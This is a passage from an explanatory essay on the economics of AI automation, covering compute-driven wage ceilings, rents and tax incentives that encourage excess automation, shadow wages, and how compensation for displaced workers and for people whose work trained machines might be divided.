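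It also doesn't reserve care plans for people. If the economy needs 1,000 care plans and people can write only 100, servers write the rest, and the cost of server time sets the price of all of them. For the same reason, Restrepo expects machines eventually to do some of every kind of "bottleneck" work, meaning work that continued growth depends on, such as producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. People are more likely to be left with work that doesn't have to expand for the economy to grow, perhaps including hospitality and the arts.

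Restrepo's model assumes that more compute can always produce more of everything people want, so abundant compute alone doesn't push wages down to $3. Thompson and colleagues question this assumption, since materials such as rare earth minerals may limit growth and people may not want more of everything as they get richer. Restrepo accepts that his argument about total wages fails if people and machines compete for other scarce resources, though he expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. If it doesn't, and data centres raise the price of both, a worker whose wage stays at $17 will find it harder to pay for rent and heating.

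Compute may also grow more slowly than Restrepo assumes. Thompson and colleagues point out that the quality-adjusted price of computer processors fell 48% a year between 1994 and 2004 but only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. These figures are old and don't cover the specialised chips that AI uses. If compute remained expensive, human work would hold its value longer.

### If physical work is much harder to automate

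Moravec's paradox is that tasks people find easy, such as walking through a cluttered room or picking up a cup, can require far more computing than tasks they find hard, such as mathematics. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) uses it to argue that people could keep a share of income by doing physical work.

In his example, the economy is half physical work and half cognitive work. Replacing an hour of physical work takes 10 million times as much compute as replacing an hour of cognitive work, and the supply of compute grows by about 22% a year. Machines take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92 years. In between, workers receive about half of all income.

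These dates depend heavily on the numbers Bara chose. Ten million is at the top of the range his estimates suggest, which starts at about 100. His economy has only about 500,000 full-time workers. If compute doubled every year, machines would take over physical work after about 27 years.

Restrepo's model already allows α to differ between tasks, though Bara describes it as assuming that all work is equally costly to automate and presents his own model as dropping that assumption. A high α for cleaning raises the ceiling on cleaners' wages and delays automation, but doesn't prevent it if compute keeps growing. As Bara acknowledges, workers permanently keep a share of income only if machines can never do some essential physical work at any price, or if compute stops growing.

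Cleaners might not gain much even then, because many people can learn to clean, including analysts who lose their jobs.

### If people want a person to do the work

Some buyers care who does the work. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where spectators value human struggle and achievement. A machine that runs faster than any athlete doesn't provide that, so its cost puts no ceiling on what the athlete can earn.

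Restrepo thinks such preferences may be weaker than they seem. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best human therapists, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any time. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". In his model, more compute can make up for the missing human touch, so α for this work is high but finite.

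Wong (2026) disagrees in *The Skill Content of AI*, arguing that AI learns from records of what people have said and done, while some skills come from living through a situation, such as noticing when a pupil has given up. In his model, no amount of compute can replace a person in a task that depends on such a skill. As machines make other things cheaper, people spend a larger share of their income on this work, and wages for it rise.

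Wong's evidence for this trend is that since 1950 the prices of healthcare, education and personal services have risen 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points a year faster than those of consumer goods. At those rates, the services become between a third and 90% more expensive relative to goods over 50 years. But higher prices don't show that every worker in these services earned more, and pay may not rise if many displaced workers can do the job.

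Wong also describes how IKEA retrained 8,500 call-centre workers as remote design consultants after a chatbot took over about 47% of its customer inquiries. The new service brought in about €1.3 billion. The example shows that losing one task can free people for another, but a machine might later be able to design rooms too. Wong's conclusion that people will always do some of the work follows from his assumption that AI can never acquire these skills, an assumption the example doesn't test.

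Sport is a more convincing case than room design because the athlete is part of what spectators pay for. A customer who only wants a comfortable living room may not care who planned it.

### Losing the easy tasks or the hard ones

Most jobs combine several tasks, and machines often take over only some of them. David Autor and Neil Thompson's account of expertise explains why this can raise or lower pay.

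Suppose the analyst spends half the day copying figures into spreadsheets and the other half judging whether companies' forecasts are believable. If AI takes over the copying, only the judgement is left. Fewer people can do that, so the analyst might earn more than $60. If AI takes over the judgement instead, the analyst is left with copying, which many more people can do, and pay might fall towards the cleaner's $17. The client may get an equally good report in both cases.

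The same software can raise pay in one job and lower it in another. Adding up figures is an easy part of an analyst's work but may be the most skilled part of a clerk's. Thompson and colleagues, citing Autor and Thompson, report that wages have historically fallen when automation disproportionately took over workers' most expert tasks.

Pay for the remaining expert tasks can rise only until a machine becomes cheaper. Firms may also have trouble replacing their experts. Catalini and colleagues argue that people acquire expertise partly by doing routine work, so automating that work removes the jobs in which beginners learn. Fewer people would then learn to check what machines produce, just as firms needed more people who could. Existing experts could earn more for a while, and a check that costs $86 could become more expensive.

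### A lower wage for the same work

Suppose robots become able to clean operating theatres as well as people do, for $10 an hour. The company's first cleaner, who works in the theatres, still brings in $35 an hour and protects patients as well as before. But the company won't pay $17 for work it can get for $10. If robots can clean the other areas equally well for the same price, cleaners will have to accept $10 or find other work.

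The lower wage accurately reflects one thing, that society now loses less when a particular cleaner stops working. Before the robot, part of the hospital would have been left dirty, whereas now the hospital can pay $10 for a robot instead. Restrepo makes the same point about whole economies. If half of all people stopped working today, he writes, the economy would collapse, but if machines could do everything and compute were abundant, "we would not be missed". The wage would then reflect the cost of replacing the cleaner with a machine, even though a clean operating theatre would matter as much to patients as it does now.

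## When the cheaper choice for a firm is the costlier one for society

When a firm replaces a worker with a machine, society gains the worker's time and relief from any harm the job was causing. The firm's savings can be larger or smaller than that gain. If they are larger, the firm may buy machines that leave people as a whole worse off, and if they are smaller, it may turn down machines that would leave people better off.

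### Two mistakes in opposite directions

Suppose a packer costs a warehouse $24 an hour, of which $22 is the wage and $2 is payroll tax. The packer could otherwise spend the hour on something worth $15. A machine can do the same packing for $20 (all these figures are invented). The warehouse buys the machine and saves $4 an hour. But the machine uses up $20 of equipment and power to free an hour worth $15, so society loses $5. If the packer's next activity brings in no tax, the gains and losses are:

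| | Change per hour |
|---|---|
| Warehouse | +$4 |
| Packer | −$7 |
| Government | −$2 |
| **Society** | **−$5** |

The packer's $7 was a worker rent. The rent and the tax only moved money from the warehouse to the packer and the government, without using up any resources. But the warehouse has to pay both, so it has good reason to avoid them.

The warehouse makes this mistake only if the machine costs between $15 and $24. At $25 it would keep the packer, which is also best for society. At $5 it would switch, and society would gain $10, though the packer would still lose $7. The danger comes from machines that are only slightly cheaper than people, a case that *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) calls "so-so automation". AI could have the same problem even if compute is cheap, because rents and taxes could easily account for a saving as small as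 the 15% estimated for GPT-5.

A firm can also make the opposite mistake, keeping a worker when a machine would cost society less, if someone else bears part of the worker's cost. Suppose another worker costs a firm $12 an hour and could produce $12 of value an hour in a safe job elsewhere. The current job also causes an average of $6 an hour in injury costs, which the public pays through hospitals and disability benefits. A machine would cost $15 an hour. The firm keeps the worker because that is $3 cheaper, but society bears $18 of costs for work that a machine could do for $15, so it loses $3 an hour.

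Some jobs have both problems. If the packer's work also caused $6 an hour in injury costs, society would gain $21 an hour from ending it, so the warehouse would be right to buy the machine for $20.

### Why firms target jobs that pay rents

Suppose two packers are equally good and could each earn $15 elsewhere. One earns $15 and the other earns $22 because of a union contract. A machine that does the same work for $20 saves the firm money only if it replaces the second packer. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, show that firms will therefore automate jobs with rents (pay above what the worker could earn elsewhere) more often than other jobs, even if inventors make machines for every kind of job equally.

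High pay doesn't always include a rent. If the $22 makes up for danger, or other employers would pay $22 for the same skill, replacing the packer saves society something worth $22. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore exclude both kinds of pay from their definition of rents. They point out that a planner looking after everyone's interests would also automate dangerous and unpleasant jobs.

Getting rid of jobs with inflated pay could make an economy less productive. Employers hire until the last worker adds only as much as that worker costs, so the last worker adds $24 an hour at a firm that has to pay $24 and $15 at one that pays $15. Moving a worker from the $15 firm to the $24 firm would therefore increase what the economy produces, and automating jobs at the $24 firm moves workers the other way.

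### How much the lost rents cost the United States

Acemoglu and Restrepo compared how pay changed between 1980 and 2016 for 500 groups of American workers, defined by education, age, sex, ethnicity and immigrant status. They estimated the share of each group's tasks that machines had taken over, using how much routine work the group did in 1980 and how heavily its industries had automated. Groups in the middle and lower middle of the pay scale lost 15% to 20% of their tasks, while people with postgraduate degrees lost few.

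If firms target rents, the better-paid members of an affected group should lose more than the worst-paid, who had no rent to lose. The data fit this prediction. For every 10 percentage points of tasks that a group lost, pay fell by about 16% in the lower part of the group and by 25% to 30% between the 70th and 90th percentiles. At the very top, pay fell by about as little as at the bottom, perhaps because machines couldn't do some of the best-paid jobs.

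Acemoglu and Restrepo also found that automation pushed people out of jobs that workers rarely quit. Low quit rates help to distinguish rents from compensating differentials, because people have no special reason to keep a job whose extra pay only makes up for bad conditions. Their measures suggest that the automated jobs paid between 19% and 45% more than the workers could have earned elsewhere, with a central estimate of 35%.

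A simplified version of their calculation shows how such rents can cancel most of automation's benefit. Suppose a worker could earn $100 elsewhere, and a machine does their current job for 30% less than they are paid.

| Rent | Worker's pay | Firm saves | Worker loses | Left for society | Share of saving cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $120 | $36.00 | $20 | $16.00 | 56% |
| 35% | $135 | $40.50 | $35 | $5.50 | 86% |
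| 50% | $150 | $45.00 | $50 | −$5.00 | 111% |

The full model, which also covers competition between groups and shifts between industries, gives about 60% for the first row and 90% for the second. Hence Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate that lost rents cancelled 60–90% of automation's productivity gains. In the central case, cost savings from automation would have raised productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by 3% over the whole period, but the loss of rents reduced that to 0.3%. Productivity rose by 30% over those years, so on this estimate nearly all the growth came from something other than automation.

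Automation would have raised average pay by about 4.5% if no rents had been lost, but it raised pay by only 0.5%. In *Study*, a 2026 MIT news article about the research, Acemoglu says, "You can reduce costs while reducing productivity."

The 60–90% estimate is much less certain than the finding that firms target well-paid jobs. The 30% cost saving comes from industrial robots in manufacturing. Acemoglu and Restrepo applied it to every kind of automation, including office software, because they lacked detailed data on the other kinds. Small errors in either the cost saving or the rent also have a large effect on the result. In the simplified calculation, a 35% rent would cancel 65% of the gain if machines saved 40%, but society would lose slightly if they saved 25%.

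The size of the rents is also uncertain. Pay differences between industries may partly reflect abilities that the census doesn't record. When Acemoglu and Restrepo instead compared laid-off workers' pay with what the same workers earned before, they got a rent of only 20%, which supports the lower end of their range. To remove the effect of working conditions, they used a 1977 survey averaged by industry, which can't capture differences between jobs in the same industry.

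Another objection is that workers could accept less pay to keep their jobs. The packer would prefer any wage above $15 to losing the job, and because of the $2 tax, the warehouse would prefer the packer to the machine at any wage below $18, so a wage of $17 would suit both. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that pay doesn't adjust this way, and acknowledge that the inefficiency disappears if firms and workers bargain successfully over both pay and staffing. In practice, a national union contract may fix the wage, or the warehouse may need to pay well to keep people motivated. The estimates also support the assumption, because workers' moves out of high-rent jobs account for about as much lost pay as the pattern of pay changes within groups does.

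The study assumes that machines took over only routine tasks, and its data end in 2016, so it can't show how AI will affect rents. It also found tentative signs that the effect had weakened, as one would expect if firms automated the jobs with the largest rents first. AI may affect rents that earlier automation did not. A firm may automate a lawyer's work too readily if licensing or bargaining power inflates the lawyer's pay, but its cost comparison is sound if the pay reflects skill that other employers would value as highly.

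### How taxes affect the choice

The United States taxes labour more heavily than machines. Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that in the 2010s it taxed labour at 25.5–33.5% and equipment and software at about 10%, a rate that fell to 5% after a tax reform in 2017.

Taxes on machines have since fallen further. Firms normally have to spread the deduction for a machine's cost over several years. According to the American tax agency, the IRS (2026), a permanent rule now lets them deduct the full cost of eligible property in the first year if they acquired it after 19 January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) estimates the share of a new investment's return that goes to tax over the investment's life. For a corporation's equipment, the change reduced that share from 10.8% to 3.3%, and for software it is now 1.8%. For research and development it is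 −47%, which means the government subsidises it.

The timing of a deduction matters because money now is worth more than money later. Suppose a company that pays 21% tax on its profits spends $100,000 on a machine that brings in $110,000 after one year and is then worthless. If the company can deduct the cost only when the revenue arrives, it pays $2,100 in tax on its $10,000 profit and earns a return of 7.9%. If it can deduct the cost immediately, its tax bill falls by $21,000, so the machine costs it only $79,000. A year later it pays $23,100 in tax on the revenue and keeps $86,900, a return of 10%, which is what it would have earned with no tax.

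The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP, 2026) argues that letting companies deduct the cost of machines immediately favours automation. It notes that a company can deduct the full cost of a $500,000 machine at once, but if it pays a worker $500,000 over ten years, it has to spread the deductions over the same period. Michel (2026), in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, replies that companies also deduct wages in the year they pay them, so immediate deduction only gives machines equal treatment. He is right on this point, because the company in ITEP's example also spreads the wages over ten years, so in both cases it gets the deduction when it spends the money.

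Even with equal deductions, the tax system can still favour machines, because a company that borrows to buy one can usually deduct the interest as well as the price. The Congressional Research Service puts the tax rate on corporate equipment bought entirely with debt at −21%, which means the tax system adds to the return.

Labour also bears taxes that machines don't. Michel accepts that employers' payroll tax is a real difference, but argues that it doesn't penalise firms for employing people because workers mostly bear it through lower pay. Even if he is right about who bears it, the tax can cause too much automation. Suppose an employer pays $20 for an hour of work, the worker keeps $15 after all taxes, and the worker values the hour at home at just under $15. A machine that does the same work for $18 saves the employer $2, but society loses about $3 because it spends $18 to free an hour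 worth about $15.

If the worker moves to another job where an employer pays $20 for the hour, the machine is a good choice for society, because the worker still produces $20 of value. Taxes on labour therefore cause excess automation mainly when displaced workers stop working. The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the tax burden on automation hurts workers* objects that Acemoglu and colleagues overlook the other work that self-checkout machines free supermarket cashiers to do. How strong that objection is depends on how many of the cashiers find other productive work.

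Michel also argues that taxes on labour and capital are similar overall, since average tax rates on investment are generally between the mid-20s and mid-30s per cent. But these averages include tax on past investments and on unusually large profits. The lower figures measure the tax on one additional machine, which is the tax that matters when a firm decides whether to buy it.

Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that the best tax rates would be about 18% on labour and 27% on capital. These rates would raise employment by 4%, but improve welfare by only as much as a 0.38% rise in consumption would. The welfare gain is smaller partly because people give up time to do the extra work. If those rates were politically impossible, Acemoglu and colleagues would add a tax of about 10% on machines, but only in tasks that people still do nearly as cheaply. They estimate that this tax would raise employment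 by 1.1%.

In a comment published with their study, the labour economist Lawrence Katz doubts that tax officials could tell which machines those are. The same kind of software may replace one worker and help another, and firms would relabel their purchases to avoid the tax. He also worries about automation that looks only slightly useful at first. Self-driving lorries might seem to do little more than replace drivers, but they could eventually make transport cheap enough to create new markets and jobs. In industries that face foreign competition, a firm that doesn't automate may lose all its business. Katz cites a French study in which automation increased employment in those industries but not in others. He thinks subsidising the wages of workers at risk may be more practical.

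### When an employer can push wages down

An employer with monopsony power can have an incentive to buy machines quickly, even though it pays workers less than their marginal revenue product. It compares the machine with the cost of employing one more person, which is higher than the wage.

Suppose a warehouse needs the work of 100 packers and must pay $20 an hour to attract that many. If it needed fewer, it could pay everyone less, and about 4% would leave for every 1% it cut pay. Now it can also rent machines that each do one packer's work for $22 an hour. Replacing all 100 packers would raise its costs, since each machine costs more than a packer's wage. But replacing 40 would save money, because the warehouse could then pay the remaining 60 less.

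| | 100 packers | 60 packers, 40 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | $20.00 | $17.60 |
| Total wages | $2,000 | $1,056 |
| Cost of machines | $0 | $880 |
| **Total cost per hour** | **$2,000** | **$1,936** |

The warehouse saves $64 an hour, but the 60 packers who stay lose $144 an hour between them. The 40 who leave have alternatives worth between $17.60 and $20 an hour, so together they lose about $45 an hour. Society therefore loses about $125 an hour. Someone comparing the $22 machine with the $20 wage would have expected the warehouse to keep all its packers.

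A minimum wage of $20 would prevent automation here, although people often expect minimum wages to speed it up. The warehouse could no longer cut the pay of the packers who stayed, so it would have no reason to rent a $22 machine in place of a $20 packer. A minimum above $22 would again give it a reason to rent the machines.

Acemoglu and Restrepo note that monopsony acts like a tax on hiring and encourages excessive automation in the same way as rents. They leave how the two interact to future research, so it isn't clear how much automation happens for this reason.

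### When cheap labour holds machines back

From 1942 to 1964, agreements between the United States and Mexico allowed American farms to hire Mexican labourers, known as braceros, for a season at a time. Almost half a million came each year at the programme's height. The American government ended the programme hoping to improve farm workers' pay and jobs.

Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, compared states that had relied heavily on braceros with states that had hired few or none. In a state where braceros had been 30% of seasonal workers, wages should have risen by about 12% if farms had carried on as before with fewer workers, or by about 3% if farms had changed only how much of their existing types of equipment they used. Clemens and colleagues found no such rise, and no increase in the employment of American farm workers.

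Machines were one reason. Harvesters that roughly doubled the tomatoes each worker could pick had been available since the late 1950s, but few Californian growers used them while they could hire braceros. They adopted the machines rapidly as soon as the programme ended. Ohio's tomato growers, whose labour supply the change did not affect, made no similar shift. Farms had no comparable machine for asparagus, strawberries, lettuce and several other crops. Clemens and colleagues studied six of these crops and found that production of five fell sharply in the affected states and stayed lower.

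Cheap labour had therefore delayed mechanisation, but the delay wasn't necessarily wasteful. If a labourer could earn very little in Mexico, society gave up little by having that person pick tomatoes in California, and the harvester may have been the costlier method. But if farms saved money by housing workers badly or exposing them to injury, the wage left out part of the cost. Clemens and colleagues studied the effect on American farm workers and didn't estimate what the braceros lost.

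From the 2000s onwards, hand car washes in Britain took a lot of business from automatic ones, a well-known case of mechanisation going into reverse. Many customers may simply prefer a hand wash. But if a hand wash is cheap because the business pays less than the legal minimum or lets dirty water run into the drains, it resembles the second example above. Suppose a wash costs the customer £8 by hand and £10 by machine, and the hand wash does £3 of damage to workers' health and to rivers. By choosing the hand wash, the customer saves £2, but society as a whole is £1 worse off. Better enforcement of labour and pollution laws would bring the price of a hand wash closer to its full cost to society, without subsidising the machine.

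### Putting a social price on a worker's time

Governments faced a version of this problem long before AI. In many poor countries, a new factory could hire people who had been producing very little on crowded family farms. The market wage made the factory look more expensive than it really was for society, and made machinery look too attractive. The economists Ian Little and James Mirrlees developed a shadow wage for judging such projects, a figure that stands for the cost to society of employing a worker. Their formula is

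shadow wage = c − (c − m)/s

Here *c* is what the worker consumes after taking the job, which equals the wage if the worker spends all of it, and *m* is the value of what the worker would otherwise have produced. The term *s* is the value of a dollar held by the government, which could invest it, divided by the value of a dollar of extra consumption by the worker. If *s* is 2, the government's dollar is worth twice as much.

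Suppose a worker earns and spends $20 a day at a new factory and would have produced $8 a day on the farm. Society loses the $8 of farm output. The other $12 comes out of money that the government could have invested, and the worker consumes it instead. That isn't a complete loss, because the worker is better off. If *s* is 2, the worker's extra $12 is worth as much as $6 of investment. The cost to society is therefore

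20 − (20 − 8)/2 = $14

A machine that did the same work for $17 would be cheaper for the firm than the $20 wage, but at a shadow wage of $14, the worker would be the better choice for society.

If a dollar is worth the same to the worker and the government, *s* is 1 and the shadow wage is $8, equal to the lost output. The packer example used this simpler approach by comparing the machine's $20 with the packer's $15 alternative. If investment is so scarce that *s* is very large, the worker's extra consumption counts for almost nothing, and the shadow wage approaches $20.

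### What it would take to use the shadow wage for AI

Unlike the wage, *m* is not easy to observe. Measuring it requires finding out what people do after AI replaces them, including how long they are out of work, what they eventually produce, and how they value time at home. Existing data are so thin that Acemoglu and Restrepo had to combine nearly four decades of an American survey and group workers into six broad occupations within each industry to measure what people lost after layoffs.

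The value of *m* also depends on how many employers automate at once. A single laid-off analyst may quickly find similar work, but if most firms replace their analysts in the same year, there will be few openings. If *m* fell from $8 to $4 in the example, the shadow wage would fall from $14 to $12. Each firm takes the job market as given, so none has reason to allow for the combined effect of their automation.

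Choosing *s* is harder still, because the formula assumes that a government is paying the wage. When a private firm automates, the savings go to its owners or customers, so *s* has to reflect how much their dollars count relative to the worker's. If a shareholder's dollar counts half as much as the worker's, *s* is 0.5 and the shadow wage is 20 − 12/0.5, or −$4. Keeping the worker would then be worthwhile even if the job produced nothing. But this is an argument for giving the worker money, which taxes and benefits could do without using up the worker's day.

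The machine's work also needs a social price. If an AI company charges $20 for an hour's work but uses $12 of computing, power and staff time, the other $8 is profit. Like the packer's rent, that profit is a transfer, in this case from one firm to another. In the first example, society would then spend $12 to free an hour worth $15, so replacing the packer would bring a gain of $3 instead of a loss of $5. However, some of the profit may be needed to develop the next system. The social price should also include the time of people who check the AI's work, valued at their own shadow wage, and any pollution from generating its electricity.

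A government could use such figures when it decides whether to automate work in its own offices and hospitals. A private firm has no reason to use them unless taxes or subsidies change what it pays. A subsidy of $5 an hour would reduce the packer's cost from $24 to $19, below the machine's $20, so the warehouse would keep the packer. But the government would struggle to limit the subsidy to jobs that were about to disappear, and would also pay it to warehouses that had never considered a machine.

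## What compensation for replaced workers should be based on

A worker can lose a great deal even when replacing them with a machine is good for society. Compensation could be based on the worker's loss, on their contribution, or on an equal share of what machines produce. Compensation for loss would return workers to the position they would have been in without the machine. Compensation for contribution would pay people for what their work added, whether to society or to the machine that replaced them. An equal share would give everyone the same amount, whatever job they had before.

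### Three ways to divide the same money

Suppose machines take over the work of the cleaner on $17 an hour and the analyst on $60, who each worked 2,000 hours a year. Replacing 70% of their pay would cost $107,800 a year. The table shows three ways to divide that sum.

| | Cleaner | Analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Former pay | $34,000 | $120,000 |
| 70% of former pay | $23,800 | $84,000 |
| In proportion to contribution | $65,500 | $42,300 |
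| Equal split | $53,900 | $53,900 |

The contribution row is based on the assumptions that an hour of well-targeted hospital cleaning saves $62 in treatment costs and that an hour of the analyst's work is worth $40 after subtracting the estimated harm done by finance. Both figures are very uncertain. If an hour of cleaning saves only $12, which is at the pessimistic end of the evidence, the cleaner's payment falls to about $24,900, almost the same as under wage replacement.

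Wage replacement avoids these estimates, but it carries over any underpayment in the old wage. If the employer paid the cleaner 15% less than marginal revenue product, each hour of the cleaner's work brought in $20. Replacing 70% of that would give the cleaner $28,000 a year, $4,200 more than the scheme pays. An executive who helped to set their own inflated salary would instead be overcompensated.

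The best argument for wage replacement is that people commit to rents and mortgages they can afford on their current pay. Losing 30% of their pay would also hurt the cleaner and the analyst equally if, as the British Treasury assumes, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. But on the same assumption, after the scheme pays out, another dollar would do the cleaner 3.5 times as much good as the analyst.

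A fixed percentage of old pay is also a rough measure of a worker's loss, which depends on what they do next. A cleaner who finds no other job and values an hour at home at $5 loses $12 an hour, or $24,000 a year, which is close to what the scheme pays. An analyst who moves to a job at $45 an hour loses $30,000 a year, so a payment of $84,000 would leave them much better off than before.

The equal split gives the cleaner $19,900 more than the old job did. Colleagues who still clean for $34,000 a year might reasonably resent this. Giving the same amount to everyone, including people who still have jobs, would remove that complaint but leave much less for each person. If ten adults shared the $107,800 instead of two, each would get $10,780, less than a third of a cleaner's pay.

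Ramamurti reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that a plurality of Americans surveyed thought every citizen should own an equal share of robots and AI systems. An equal share makes more sense as a claim on everything machines produce than as compensation for a particular job.

### Whether the analyst deserves more

Some people would defend the analyst's $84,000 by saying that the analyst deserved the old salary. The full argument has four steps:

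1. Competition pays workers their marginal product.
2. A worker's marginal product is what that worker contributes to society.
3. People deserve income in proportion to what they contribute.
4. They still deserve that income after a machine takes over their work.

The first two steps come from Clark, and the economist Gregory Mankiw made the third explicit. His *Spreading the Wealth Around* (2010) proposed a "Just Deserts Theory", under which people who contribute more are entitled to more, and higher pay is not merely an incentive. He pointed out that few people resent J.K. Rowling's fortune, whereas many resent the bonuses of bankers whose firms survived only because of a government bailout. He took this as a sign that people care whether pay matches contribution.

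Mankiw doesn't think markets always match pay to contribution. He would tax work that harms bystanders and subsidise work that benefits them, such as basic research. If the estimate for finance is right, his theory implies a tax that would cut the analyst's pay from $60 to $40 an hour. He also accepts payments to the poor, arguing that most people want less poverty but would prefer someone else to pay for it.

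#### Marginal product as a measure of contribution

Amartya Sen rejected the second step in a 1982 essay excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must Read* (2014). He argued that marginal product helps decide where to add resources but can't show who produced how much of a joint result. He also observed that an Indian barber may do as much as a British barber but will certainly earn far less.

The economist Peter Bauer, whose book Sen was reviewing, replied in The New York Review of Books that nobody had taken income from the Indian barber. Bauer thought the general level of income reflects a society's aptitudes, motivations and government policies. If he was right, the barber's pay depends largely on things other than the barber's work.

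Automation creates the same difficulty within one country. In the earlier example, a better algorithm cut the value of an hour of analysis from $60 to $30. If marginal product measures desert, the analyst now deserves half as much for an equally good report. A defender of desert can accept this or measure contribution some other way, in which case wages no longer measure what people deserve.

Heath rejects the second step too, and concludes that wages have little to do with justice. Boettke, Candela and Woltz, in *Is the Market Wage the Just Wage?*, reply that he is criticising a model of markets in equilibrium rather than real markets. Herzog (2018), in *Just Wages in Which Markets?*, agrees that the idea of a just wage is problematic, but argues that people can still recognise some wages as unjust, for example because of discrimination. Her position would let us correct for the effect of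 prejudice on a cleaner's compensation without working out what cleaners deserve.

Mankiw has another argument that doesn't require measuring anyone's contribution. Suppose any group may leave society with its own time and talents and trade only among its members. Society must then offer every group at least as much as that group could get by leaving. The economists Gerard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved that, as the number of people grows, only the results of competitive markets meet this condition. But the proof takes people's initial property as given, so a robot's owner who leaves takes the robot, while a cleaner takes only their labour. If everyone started with an equal share of the robots, the same argument would support a very different distribution.

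#### How much is luck

The third step, that people deserve income in proportion to their contribution, faces the objection that contributions depend on luck. Knight (1966), in *Abstract Economics as Absolute Ethics*, argues that what people produce depends much more on their biological and social inheritance than on their own past efforts. In Equitable Growth's *Evening Must-Read*, the economist Robert Solow argues against Mankiw that being born smart, tall or gorgeous can raise the market value of someone's work but not what they deserve.

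The philosopher Michael Sandel, in *The Tyranny of Merit* (2020), adds that people are lucky if they live in a society that happens to want their talents. LeBron James's talent for basketball would have earned him little in Renaissance Florence, where fresco painters were in demand. Sandel also says that meeting demand is not the same as contributing something valuable, since a casino owner can earn far more than a nurse.

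Heath thinks it is a mistake to dismiss talent as luck. He argues that critics who do so end up treating the capacity for hard work as luck too. Nobody could then deserve anything for effort, and the same reasoning would undermine every other kind of responsibility. He notes that Knight, Hayek and Milton Friedman originally used the idea that talent is luck to challenge socialists, asking why they objected to income from inherited wealth but not from inborn talent.

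Heath's reply is effective against the view that everything is due to luck, but less so against Solow, who distinguishes effort from luck, or against Sandel's point about demand. For example, an analyst can be fully responsible for ten years of hard study without being responsible for the algorithm that halved the value of that study.

Napoletano lists philosophers who base desert on effort or on the burdens a job imposes, rather than on contribution. On either basis, a cleaner who does heavy work might deserve more than an analyst who sits all day. Mankiw's theory also has no rule for converting a degree of desert into an amount of money, a gap that Baumann (2014), in *Defending the One Percent?*, calls the "missing desert function". Even if the analyst deserves more than the cleaner, the theory gives no reason why the analyst should earn 3.5 times as much.

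#### Desert after the job has gone

Compensation depends on the fourth step, which doesn't follow from the others. If people deserve income because they contribute, their claim seems to end when they stop contributing. Mankiw's theory could justify paying the analyst $60 an hour for analysis, but it gives no obvious reason to keep paying $42 an hour once nobody needs that analysis. The analyst can still claim compensation for a loss, or under a contract that promised redundancy pay, but neither claim is based on desert.

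Under Hayek's distinction between value and merit, a fall in the analyst's pay means that the analyst's time is now more useful elsewhere. It doesn't imply that the analyst has done anything to deserve less.

Another objection is that judgments of desert concern one person at a time, while a fair division of money depends on everyone who has a claim to it. Hurka (2014), in *Desert*, attributes this argument to the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. The objection matters more as automation spreads. Replacing 70% of one analyst's salary may cost a town very little, but doing so for every analyst there could leave too little for people in greater need.

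Knight thought no single principle could settle such conflicts. He argued that rewarding productivity has some moral force and keeps people producing, but that a society must also consider need, sacrifice and extreme inequality. He saw no formula for the best compromise. He added that much of any population can't produce enough to live at a tolerable standard. If machines push the wages of many more people below that level, society will have to give more weight to need.

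### People whose work trained the machine

Workers can have a claim to compensation because they helped to create a machine, because they lost a job to it, or both. Suppose 1,000 cleaners wear cameras while they work, and a developer uses the recordings to train a cleaning robot. A cleaner who retires before the robot arrives has contributed but lost nothing, while a cleaner in another country may lose a job to the robot without having contributed.

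The cleaners' wage of $17 an hour paid for clean floors. Whether it also paid for the recordings, as the employer might claim, depends on what the cleaners agreed to. Napoletano gives the example of a garden shop that takes a customer's money and keeps the seeds. This is unjust because the shop broke the agreement, and explaining why doesn't require claiming that the customer deserved the seeds. Using recordings without permission could likewise be wrong, however little each one adds.

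Setting the size of the claim is harder. Suppose the robot brings in $3 million a year after all other costs, and it needs recordings from at least 900 of the 1,000 cleaners. Each cleaner's marginal contribution is zero, because the robot would work just as well without that one person's recordings. But the recordings together are worth the whole $3 million, because there would be no robot without them.

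The Shapley value is a way of dividing the money in such cases. Suppose the developer and the 1,000 cleaners join the project one at a time in random order, and each gets credit for whatever their arrival adds. The robot starts working once the developer and 900 cleaners have joined, so whoever completes that group gets credit for the full $3 million. The developer completes it only by arriving after at least 900 cleaners, which happens in 101 of the 1,001 possible positions. Each person's share is their average credit over all the orders, so the developer gets about 10% of the money and the cleaners share the rest.

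| Recordings the robot needs | Each cleaner's share if counted separately | Each cleaner's share if counted as one group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $30 | $1,500 |
| 900 | $2,697 | $1,500 |

If recordings from any ten cleaners were enough, the developer would almost always be the missing participant, and each cleaner would get $30. The result also depends on whether the cleaners count as individuals or as a group. If they join as a single group, the group and the developer are equally indispensable, and each gets half. Someone has to make that choice before the claim can be settled by arithmetic.

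The price cleaners would accept for their recordings isn't a reliable guide either. Suppose the robot will cost each of them $2,000 a year in lost wages, or $2 million in total. Acting together, they could refuse to sell for less than that. But the developer can manage without any one cleaner's recordings, so a cleaner who refused alone wouldn't save the job. Each cleaner would therefore do better to accept even $50, although they would all end up worse off if everyone did.

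Many of the people whose writing trained today's AI systems are dead or impossible to identify, so nobody can pay them individually. One way to think about their contribution is through an old argument about land. Fiorito and Vatiero, in *On John Bates Clark's "Naive Productivity Ethics"*, describe economist Thomas Nixon Carver's 1901 review of Clark's book. Carver argued that someone can agree that land produces part of a harvest and still deny that the landlord produced anything, because the land would exist without the landlord. He thought capital was different because it wouldn't exist without people who provide it.

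An AI system has something in common with both. Its developer paid for the engineers and computers, and has a better claim to the income than Carver's landlord does. But the developer didn't create the accumulated knowledge in the training data. The part of the income that comes from this knowledge is a good candidate for sharing equally, though nobody has a reliable way to measure it.

### What people lose besides pay

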